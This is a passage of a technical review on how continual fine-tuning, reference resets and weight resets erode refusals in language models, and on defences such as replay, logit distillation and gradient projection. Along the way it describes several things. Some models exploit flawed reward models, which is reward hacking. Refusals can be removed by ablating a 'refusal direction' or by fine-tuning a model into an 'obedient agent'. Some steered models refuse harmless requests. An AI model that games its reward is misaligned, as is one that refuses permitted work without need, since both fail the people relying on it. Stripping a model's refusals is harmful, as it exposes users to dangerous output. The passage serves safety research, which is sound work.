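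The project consisted of eight consecutive training runs. Towards the end of the first, the model's scores on competitive programming problems collapsed. The researchers began the second run with a reset and changed no other settings, and the model improved further. This is the clearest evidence that the reset helped, because in later runs they also changed the data, the rewards and the maximum response length. By the end, scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

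These resets helped the models keep learning, but at least part of the obstacle was the KL penalty rather than a loss of plasticity in the weights. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a more regular schedule, in which the reference policy is reset to the current policy every 200 to 500 steps, or when the KL divergence spikes or progress stalls. The optimiser keeps its running averages. Over 3,000 steps, the regular schedule alone gives 6 to 15 resets.

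*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes using a reset when developers want to change a model's old behaviour. Training gradually moves the model's reasoning into another language, and late in the process the reference is reset to a more recent version of the model, because an old reference would hold the model back. Removing the reset and the KL penalty together substantially reduced performance, but the experiment doesn't show how much the reset alone contributed.

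Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reference resets more directly. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and to follow general instructions. The figures below show how often a judge preferred a model's response to a reference response. The judge was a separate reward model for summaries and GPT-4.1 nano for instruction following.

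| Task and model | KL penalty with fixed reference | KL penalty with reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

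Resets helped a lot with three of the four summarising models and made little difference or did harm elsewhere. According to the researchers, a model often exploits a flawed reward model by finding a narrow peak, where a small change in the response would lose the reward. Long training between resets moves the model to flatter regions, where the reward model makes fewer mistakes. In one run with Pythia 1B, the reward model did become more accurate as the region around the model grew flatter. Lowering β instead of resetting did not work as well. Reference resets can therefore bring a model closer to what its developers want, as long as the reward measures it.

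### Why the direction of a reset matters

Elastic Reset moves a model back towards an earlier version. A reference reset discards the earlier version as a standard, and a short calculation shows what can follow. Pinsker's inequality says that

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models can give to any set of responses. Suppose that each stage of training, from one reset to the next, ends with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 from that stage's reference. TV is then at most √0.01 = 0.1, so the probability of refusing a given request can change by at most 10 percentage points per stage.

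This limit holds however long training lasts if the reference stays fixed, but the limits add up if the reference moves forward after every stage. A model that refuses a request 98% of the time at release is then guaranteed to refuse it at least 88% of the time after one stage, but only at least 48% after five. After ten stages the bound on TV is 1, which is true of any two models and so gives no guarantee. These figures assume the worst case, in which every stage pushes the model the same way. Changes in unrelated directions would partly cancel.

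A KL penalty doesn't guarantee even the limit of 0.02 per stage. It makes divergence costly, and a large enough reward can outweigh the cost. With a penalty of weight β, the best possible model gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each reset replaces π_ref with the model from the stage just completed, so the exponential factor compounds. Ackermann and colleagues show that the best model after i stages is the same as the best model after a single stage with the weaker penalty β/i.

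For example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request with odds of 99 to 1, β is 0.1, and a faulty reward model scores compliance 0.1 higher than refusal. Training each stage to its optimum divides the odds of refusing by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.72. The refusal rate is 97% after one stage, 40% after five and below 1% after ten. With a fixed reference, the refusal rate would stay at 97%. In the fifth stage, the rate falls from 64% to 40%, a KL divergence of about 0.12, which is six times the supposed limit.

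If the reward model favoured refusal instead, the same resets would strengthen refusal. Resets are a problem for behaviours that the reward scores wrongly or ignores. The data in *Scaling Up RL* had no category for harmful requests, so a change in refusals would have affected the rewards and the KL penalty only through its effects on other responses. A developer could update the reference model for mathematics and keep the release version as the reference for a fixed set of harmful requests, but none of these experiments tried that.

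### UNDO: adding noise and then copying the old behaviour

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used a form of shrink-and-perturb to remove abilities from language models. Ordinary unlearning trains a model to stop showing an ability, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the ability back. The researchers showed this with a 100-million-parameter model that had learned both English and Korean. Even after they trained it until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a model that had never seen Korean, it relearned Korean much faster than the other model learned it.

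Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. A randomly initialised network trained this way on the same outputs was slow to learn Korean, so distillation had passed on the behaviour without the hidden ability. However, training a whole network from scratch takes a lot of compute.

Their method UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is a compromise. It first suppresses the ability with ordinary unlearning. It then makes a damaged copy of the model, with weights

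(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is noise of the kind used to initialise a network. Finally, the damaged copy learns to imitate the undamaged one until it regains 95% of its performance on the abilities worth keeping, or has been through the pretraining data once. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual initial size.

The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. Larger values made the removed ability harder to relearn but required more distillation. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation. The amount of shrinking mattered much more than the amount of noise. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the researchers used α = 0.25 and no noise. The model became slower to relearn hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, but its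 score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower. The researchers suspect that the model needed more distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

These experiments measured how fast a removed ability returned, not plasticity in general, and they did not test refusals. They show that a trained behaviour can be restored after very heavy damage to the weights if an undamaged copy is available to reteach it. Before resetting a model to restore its plasticity, developers could save a frozen copy and afterwards distil its refusals into the reset model. The distillation prompts would have to include requests that the frozen copy refuses. Developers would need to measure the refusal rate separately, because a model could regain 95% of its general performance while its refusals lagged behind.

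Even if a reset fully restored the old refusal rate, the reset model might differ from the earlier one in how easily it loses that rate. The two models that hardly differed in their treatment of Korean reacted very differently to further training. A developer would therefore also have to train the reset model further and test its refusals again.

### The lack of a direct test

No published experiment seems to have applied a plasticity-restoring reset to a safety-trained language model and compared its refusals or values before and after. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closest. The study used two pairs of models, each pair consisting of a safety-trained model and its unaligned base version, and copied parts of the first into the second. Copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention weights, on every benchmark of malicious requests.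 (MLP layers are the parts of the network that process each token separately.)

A base model with safety-trained attention weights is much the same as a safety-trained model whose MLP layers have been reset to their earlier values, so the result suggests that such a reset would remove most of the refusals. Continual backpropagation and self-normalized resets both act on hidden units, which in a language model are in the MLP layers. They would therefore change the part of the network that matters most for refusals, though only a few units at a time. The damage would be hard to predict by adding up the effects of single resets, because the effects of MLP blocks were not additive in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. A selected subset of the blocks gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than all of them together.

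Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay in pretraining makes language models more plastic. They also fine-tuned their models for safety and rated the harmfulness of the responses from 0 to 4. This experiment tested how well a more plastic model learns safe behaviour, but not whether the model retains that behaviour, and it involved no resets.

A direct test would need a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests and has also lost plasticity. Researchers could apply each method at the lowest strength that restores the model's ability to learn an unfamiliar language. They would measure the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate immediately afterwards to see what the reset erased, and again after more training on harmless data to see whether that training restores it. A second copy of the model could go through the same training without a reset, since the training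 may weaken refusals by itself.

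## Experiments that fine-tune a model on one task after another

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when all the training data is harmless and no noise or resets are added. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained the chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) and Llama-2-7b-Chat (Meta) for one pass on ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm. The figures below are the share of responses that scored 5, a strict version of the attack success rate (ASR).

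| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes through the data did not always increase it. With every dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

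Qi and colleagues then added refusals of harmful requests to the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training, the share of harmful responses was 21.8% with 250 such examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. These shares are lower than the 31.8% without the refusals but well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning, and increasing the number of examples from 250 to 1,000 did not reduce the share.

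They suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training the model to follow instructions also makes it more likely to follow harmful ones.

### How much the measurements vary

Most such experiments train one model once, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) made 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models to see how much the results depend on chance (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which fix chance elements such as the order of the examples, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests.

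Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly made the models substantially more compliant with unsafe requests in every case, which supports the basic finding, but the size of the effect varied. After four passes through Dolly, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Rates also varied between repeated tests of a single model, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model responded to a request to insult Asian students with a reprimand on one attempt and the insults on another. A difference of a few percentage points between updates to a continually learning model could therefore easily be due to chance.

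Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less harm than training on answers written by people, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made the model slightly safer. They conclude that the damage comes from what is new in the data, not from the fine-tuning process itself. But the result is consistent with both forgetting and the tension with helpfulness. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them should move the weights very little and cause little damage under either explanation.

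GPT-4o-mini became safer after fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service. Fraser and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, which would hide the effect of fine-tuning itself.

### Three tasks in six orders

A continually learning model goes through many rounds of training, but there is much less evidence about sequences of rounds than about single rounds. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, found that models forget more of their safety training when it comes before task training than when it comes after, as one would expect if the most recent training has the most influence. The models also forgot more of the safety information about certain groups of people. *SafeAnchor* (2026), which proposes a defence based partly on projecting weight updates, reports that earlier defences deal with only a single task.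 *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* does test a defence, which filters the training examples, over a sequence of tasks.

The most detailed study of how safety erodes is *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks: completing Python code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, which the models went through three times. The researchers trained a low-rank adapter for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next. They ran the tasks in all six orders and, after every task, sent the model 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful.

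The attack success rate (ASR) was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama before this training. The table shows the ASR after the first, second and third tasks.

| Order of tasks | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2% → 72.5% → 76.2% | 30.4% → 30.4% → 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4% → 72.9% → 57.9% | 10.4% → 22.1% → 19.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3% → 66.2% → 74.6% | 28.7% → 30.4% → 52.1% |
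| Code, science, summaries | 59.2% → 75.0% → 73.8% | 30.4% → 34.6% → 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3% → 75.8% → 67.1% | 28.7% → 38.8% → 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4% → 62.5% → 62.5% | 10.4% → 22.1% → 27.9% |

Every sequence ended with a less safe model. The average final rate was 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. The rate rose even when the tasks did not vary, by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama after training on three successive batches of code.

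The order of the tasks made a big difference. Llama's rate ended at 19.6% in one order and 52.1% in another, after training on the same examples. Science questions raised its rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but sequences that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. Chance in training can't explain gaps this large, because when the researchers repeated the first order with three seeds, the final rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. The choice of test requests matters more than chance in training. When the researchers used 320 harmful requests from another benchmark, OR-Bench, instead of HarmBench, the standard deviation across the six orders fell from 7.4 points to 2.8 for Mistral and from 12.2 to 5.1 for Llama. Some of the effect of order may therefore be specific to HarmBench.

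In 8 of the 24 cases where a model went on to a second or third task, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests afterwards, although the training data contained no refusals. Six of those eight cases involved code. Training on code raised the rate at which Mistral fulfilled harmful requests when code came first, but lowered it every time code followed another task. The rate seems to depend more on the latest task than on damage accumulated over the sequence. Right after training on code, Mistral's rate was always between 57.9% and 67.1%.

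Averaging over the six orders after each task gives a smoother picture:

| | Before | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

Training on the first task caused most of the damage in both models. This fits the elasticity theory, in which further training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, better than it fits the curvature theory, in which damage speeds up. But the measurements are about 900 updates apart, so they would not show whether the damage started slowly and then sped up within the first task.

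The over-refusal rate fell at the same time. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, Llama's refusal rate fell from 72.4% to 12.3% and Mistral's from 13.0% to 4.0%. So the models had become less likely to refuse requests of any kind, which made Llama much better for users whose harmless questions sound dangerous.

Each sequence had only three tasks and about 2,800 updates, which is very short for a model that is supposed to learn for years. Plasticity loss took far more updates to appear in the language rotation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure plasticity, and although their task scores show that the models learned each task, they don't show whether the models learned the third less efficiently than they would have at the start. Their adapters also changed only the attention weights. *Localizing Safety Alignment* found that refusals depend mainly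 on the MLP weights, so training that changes those too might do more damage.

### Replaying refusals or the original model's scores

Replay, the mixing of stored examples into new training data, is the obvious remedy. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that a stored example can teach a model in two different ways, which earlier work had often combined. They separated them with the following training loss:

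L = CE(task) + β · CE(replay) + α · MSE(logits)

CE is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. The first term trains the model on the new task. The second is supervised replay, which trains the model to reproduce a stored response, such as a refusal. The third is logit distillation, which penalizes the mean squared difference (MSE) between the current model's logits and those of the original model on the same stored text. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

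An example with invented numbers shows how the distillation term differs from supervised replay. Suppose that only two tokens could begin the reply to some harmful request, and the original model gives the refusing one a logit of 5 and the complying one a logit of 3. Probabilities are proportional to e⁵ and e³, so the model refuses 88% of the time. Training on German summaries then moves both logits to 4, which lowers the refusal rate to 50%. The distillation term is now ((4 − 5)² + (4 − 3)²)/2 = 1, and it pulls the model back to 88% and no further. Supervised replay keeps pushing the model past 88%, because its loss there is still −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, and keeps shrinking as the probability of refusal approaches 100%.

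The 500 stored examples were 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. The researchers chose prompts that the original model had handled properly. They added all 500 to the 5,000 examples of each task, so over three tasks with three passes each, the model trained on every stored example nine times. They compared plain training (α = β = 0), each replay term alone, and both together. The results are averages over the first three task orders in the table above, so the figures for plain training differ slightly from the six-order averages. XSTest is an easier set of harmless prompts than OR-Bench-hard.

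| Model and training | Attack success rate (ASR) | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Plain training | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Logit distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain training | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
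| Supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Logit distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

With supervised replay, Mistral fulfilled only two or three of the 240 harmful requests, but it also refused two thirds of the harder harmless prompts. Distillation kept Mistral close to the original model on both measures, so it still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests. Whether that counts as success depends on how the original model behaved. For Llama, distillation preserved the original's low attack success rate (ASR), but also its refusal of most of the harder harmless prompts.

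Using both terms gave Llama about the same safety as supervised replay alone, with less than half as much over-refusal on XSTest. Combining them helped Mistral less and made it somewhat less safe. When the stored examples were split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts, with both terms on, Mistral's over-refusal on the harder test fell by 11 to 15 points and its attack success rate (ASR) rose by 1 to 6 points. This split was tested in two of the task orders.

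Logit distillation is close to using a fixed reference for harmful requests, a safeguard that the experiments with reference resets did not test. Its benefit should grow as the sequence of tasks gets longer, but three tasks are too few to show this. It also protects the model's behavior only on the kinds of requests that the stored prompts represent.

The choice of method had little effect on how well the models learned their tasks. Mistral's final code score, which measures similarity to the correct completion, rose from 9.8 to between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. Replay also slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks. Task scores alone would therefore show almost no difference between a model that fulfils 70% of harmful requests and one that refuses two thirds of the harder harmless prompts.

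A smaller check with a third model, Gemma-2-9B, showed the same contrast. Plain training raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the six orders, while with both replay terms the average was 2.1%. All these figures come from automated judges and a fixed list of direct requests, so they don't show how well the models would resist someone who adapts each request to get around a refusal.

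### The refusal direction

If refusals depended on one identifiable thing inside a model, developers could monitor it directly after each update instead of relying on test requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a candidate. They ran models on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activations. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

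r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The researchers calculated such a difference for every layer and for several token positions just after the instruction, then kept the one that controlled refusals best. To test it, they removed the component along r from every activation x:

x′ = x − r̂ r̂ᵀx

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Across 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, this stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding r had the opposite effect. One model then declined to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

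Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recalculated the direction after each task and compared it with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: ASR | Llama: similarity | Llama: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
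| Logit distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

In Mistral, plain training and supervised replay both turned the direction by a little over 40 degrees, but plain training produced the least safe model in the comparison and supervised replay the safest. Distillation turned it by only about 13 degrees and left a model that fulfilled 46.7% of harmful requests. Adding supervised replay to distillation reduced this to 7.1% with hardly any further rotation. A large rotation therefore does not prove that a model has become less safe. An unchanged direction suggests at best that the model still behaves roughly as it did before, which is unsafe if it already complied with half of harmful requests.

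Refusals can also stop depending on the direction. In the original Llama, removing it eliminated 69% of refusals on 60 harmful prompts. Removing it eliminated 71% after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay, even though the researchers had recalculated the direction from the retrained model. That model refused practically all of the prompts, and evidently had another way of refusing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado do not conclude that refusal had spread over many directions, because a single direction in another layer might explain the result equally well.

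Other work gives some reason to expect that refusal has more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own direction. Refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which may be why a single direction had seemed sufficient. But removing a direction left several components of refusal in place. A monitor that follows only one direction through years of updates could miss changes in the others.

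### Lost knowledge or lost access

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still have most of what its safety training taught it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that much apparent forgetting is of this kind. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten conversations that gave it a new identity as an obedient agent, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten refusals that the original model had written, and the score returned to about 99%. They thought it implausible that ten examples could erase the effects of safety training, which typically uses more than 100,000.

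To distinguish losing knowledge from losing access to it, researchers trained a small model on facts about invented people. The model first learned details such as the birthdays and employers of 100,000 people, then learned to answer questions about them. When it was next trained on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps.

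To check whether the model still held the facts, the researchers retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original group and tested them on the other half. Since the people don't exist, a copy could answer correctly only if the facts were still in its weights. Accuracy after this retraining was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for a copy from the end of training on the new group. The model had kept the facts but lost the ability to produce them when asked.

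This is strong evidence about facts, but the evidence about refusals is weaker, because a model might be able to learn to refuse from ten examples whether or not it remembers any earlier safety training. Giving the same ten refusals to a model that never had safety training would help to settle this. The three-task sequences provide some evidence that models do remember it, since refusals appeared to recover after training on code that contained no refusals. Zheng and colleagues saw task scores rebound similarly in a sequence of eight tasks from the same benchmark as those three. But the judge in the three-task experiment counted harmful responses, not refusals, so a model that answered harmful requests badly after training on code would also have seemed safer.

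Zheng and colleagues traced the loss of access largely to the bottom layers, the first to process the text. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the first group of people from 11% to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. In the obedient-agent experiment, freezing the bottom six layers cut the share of successful attacks from 99.8% to 1.2%. The researchers present this as evidence about forgetting, not as a defence against attacks. Freezing layers also reduced plasticity. In a separate test where a model had to learn corrected facts, freezing six layers lowered its success rate from 62% to 51%.

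If refusals usually survive in this hidden form, developers could restore them with little training after each update. This repair assumes the model can still learn quickly, and nobody has tried it on a model that has lost plasticity. Shrinking or resetting the weights might also destroy the hidden refusals, in which case the repair would take many more than ten examples.

### A toy model of fading refusals

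Test requests may reveal that a model is losing its refusal behaviour only when the loss is well advanced. A 2026 forum post describes an experiment in which a very small language model was trained on an ordinary skill and a refusal behaviour, then on an unrelated task. The refusal margin, which is the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying, was recorded every few steps. Because the experiment used such a small model and only three seeds, it can suggest what to look for in real systems but can't show how they behave.

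The margin drifted down smoothly from about 10, halving every 40 to 150 steps. Refusal collapsed at step 210 in one run, 300 in another and 2,000 in the third, although the runs were nearly identical.

A regular decline in the margin can lead to such irregular failures. For example, if the margin halves every 100 steps, it takes about 330 steps to fall from 10 to 1 and another 330 to fall from 1 to 0.1. By then the curve is almost flat, and a tiny disturbance can determine whether refusal fails now or hundreds of steps later. A refusal test would show no change for most of that time. The same concern arose with the safety basin.

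In a control condition, the new task used a separate vocabulary. The model kept refusing to the end in two of the three runs, but the margin still shrank by about 36%. The author noticed the smooth decline only afterwards and presents it as exploratory. One half of a prediction made in advance held up better than the other. An alarm based on internal signals went off at step 60, well before refusal failed in any of the three main runs, but too late for the ordinary skill, where accuracy had dropped below 90% within the first 20 steps.

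## Methods for keeping refusals during further training

Replay and logit distillation, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared, protect refusals by adding terms to the training loss. Developers can also choose which examples the model trains on, alter each batch's gradient, keep the weights near their old values, or blend the trained model with an earlier one. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Those stages overlap in a model that never stops training, so sorting methods by what they constrain is more useful.

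A method for keeping refusals suits a continually learning model only if the model can still learn new tasks and doesn't start refusing harmless requests. The method must also keep working over many updates, but most of these methods have been tested on only one.

### Choosing the training examples

The simplest protection leaves the training procedure alone and drops the examples that do the most damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes a filter that works on each batch as follows:

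1. Calculate the model's error on every example, and set aside examples whose error is more than one standard deviation from the batch average.
2. Calculate the length of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train only on the fifth of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median.

A large gradient means the model's current answer is far from the target answer. The researchers suspected that such examples do the most to reverse the changes made by alignment training. They trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The figures below are averages over the training stages.

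| Model | ASR, all examples | ASR, random fifth | ASR, selected fifth | Task score, all examples | Task score, selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% | 58.1% |

Training on a random fifth of the data also lowered the attack success rate (ASR), so part of the benefit comes from training less. The task scores reflect both how much the model learned and how much it retained. Right after mathematics training, Qwen3-4B solved 69.9% of the problems with the filter and 76.6% without it. Two tasks later, it solved 61.8% with the filter and 40.4% without it. The filter therefore reduced new learning somewhat but prevented a lot of forgetting.

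The filter drops the examples with the largest gradients. These had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, whereas the aligned model tends to write long ones. Their content was not unusual. The filter might therefore make it harder to teach a model to answer tersely. The result is also hard to reconcile with *When Safety Routing Breaks*, where the size of the examples' gradients made little difference. Answer length might explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have tested this.

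In the same experiments, a KL penalty against the original model barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, whose ASR was 33.5% with it. One would expect this if the penalty compares the two models only on harmless training prompts. The researchers also used the VISAGE score to measure the safety basin, the range of random noise that refusals survive. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 after training on 3,000 random instructions, and to 65.5 after training on 3,000 examples with moderate gradients. Noise that was harmless at release could therefore damage refusals after some fine-tuning, although the researchers did not test noise added to restore plasticity.

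The filter also kept attack success rates low in two other task orders. Training took about 1.5 times as long with the filter, and the researchers did not measure over-refusal.

Developers can also add examples instead of removing them. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which safety examples are worth adding when only a few are available. They mixed 50 examples of one kind at a time into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Refusing harmful requests worked better than answering them safely, and better than either refusing or safely answering harmless requests. They then drew refusals evenly from different categories of harm.

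| Safety examples added | ASR, random choice | ASR, refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Choosing the refusal examples carefully helps most when there are around 100 or 150 of them and hardly matters at 1,000. Over-refusal rose as the researchers added more examples, which is a reason to prefer a small, well-chosen set. The main experiment seems to have used the base version of Llama 2, which has no trained refusals to lose, so it may measure how well a model learns to refuse rather than how well it keeps refusing. But with 100 examples, spreading the refusals over categories also lowered a harm score in the aligned Llama-3-Instruct, from 0.83 to 0.70 on a scale of 0 to 4. Each experiment involved only one round of training.

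### Projecting the gradient

Orthogonal gradient projection removes the part of each training step that would affect a protected behaviour. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) proposed it to preserve performance on old tasks.

Suppose a network has only two weights. The gradient of the error on some stored refusals is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The gradient of the error on the new task is g = (1, −2). Ordinary training on the new task moves the weights against g, so with a step size of 0.1 the ordinary step is (−0.1, 0.2). To a first approximation, this lowers the error on the new task by 0.5 and raises the error on the refusals by 0.1.

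Projection first measures how much of g lies along u. This is the product u·g = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. It then subtracts that part:

g − (u·g)u = (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The new step is (−0.16, 0.12). It leaves the refusal error unchanged, since 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0, and lowers the error on the new task by 0.4, a fifth less than the original step would have. With several protected directions, the method subtracts the part of g along each.

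Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used this projection to protect general abilities during safety training, rather than to protect safety during other training. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions from 64.3% to 57.3%, while training with projection lowered it only to 63.0%. The score for resisting harmful requests rose from 44.8% to 87.4% with projection, nearly as high as the 90.5% reached without it. Projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

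The calculation holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. When Sun and colleagues calculated the protected directions only once, a score for factual questions fell from 3.3% to 1.5%, about as low as with no projection. Recalculating every five steps kept it at 3.35%. The choice of examples also mattered, since a direction calculated from examples of helpfulness alone left the score at 1.9%. If the same is true of refusals, projection will protect only the kinds of refusal for which developers stored examples.

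Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that safety has its own directions in weight space that a defence could protect. They fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness no faster. They conclude that the directions matter for learning in general, and that defences of this type face a fundamental limit.

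Their experiment is strong evidence against filtering a finished update. It is weaker evidence against projection during training, because the model may still learn the task through other weight changes when some are blocked. They also chose directions by how far alignment training had moved the weights, while projection methods choose them by their effect on stored examples.

### SafeAnchor over five domains

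*SafeAnchor* is the most thorough test of projection over a sequence of updates. The method trains a low-rank adapter for each new domain. Before training, it uses 500 safety examples to estimate which directions in each adapter layer most affect the model's responses to those examples. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect. During training, the method removes the gradient's component along those directions, less strictly in layers that matter little for safety. A KL penalty also discourages changes in the model's responses to the 500 prompts.

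After training on each domain, the researchers send the model 200 harmful requests. If its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, they train it for 200 steps on a mix of safety examples and data from the current domain. Finally, they recalculate the protected directions, combine them with the old ones and discard the weakest.

The table shows an average of scores for refusal, truthfulness and lack of social bias in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

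| After training on | Unprotected | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

After three domains, the protected model had learned almost as well as the unprotected one, with an average task score of 61.4 against 62.7. The order of the first three domains made little difference. Across all six orders, the final safety score was between 83.9 and 85.2 with SafeAnchor and between 40.5 and 44.9 without protection. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found much larger effects of order. They measured only the attack success rate, while the safety score here averages it with truthfulness and bias, which might have hidden some of the variation.

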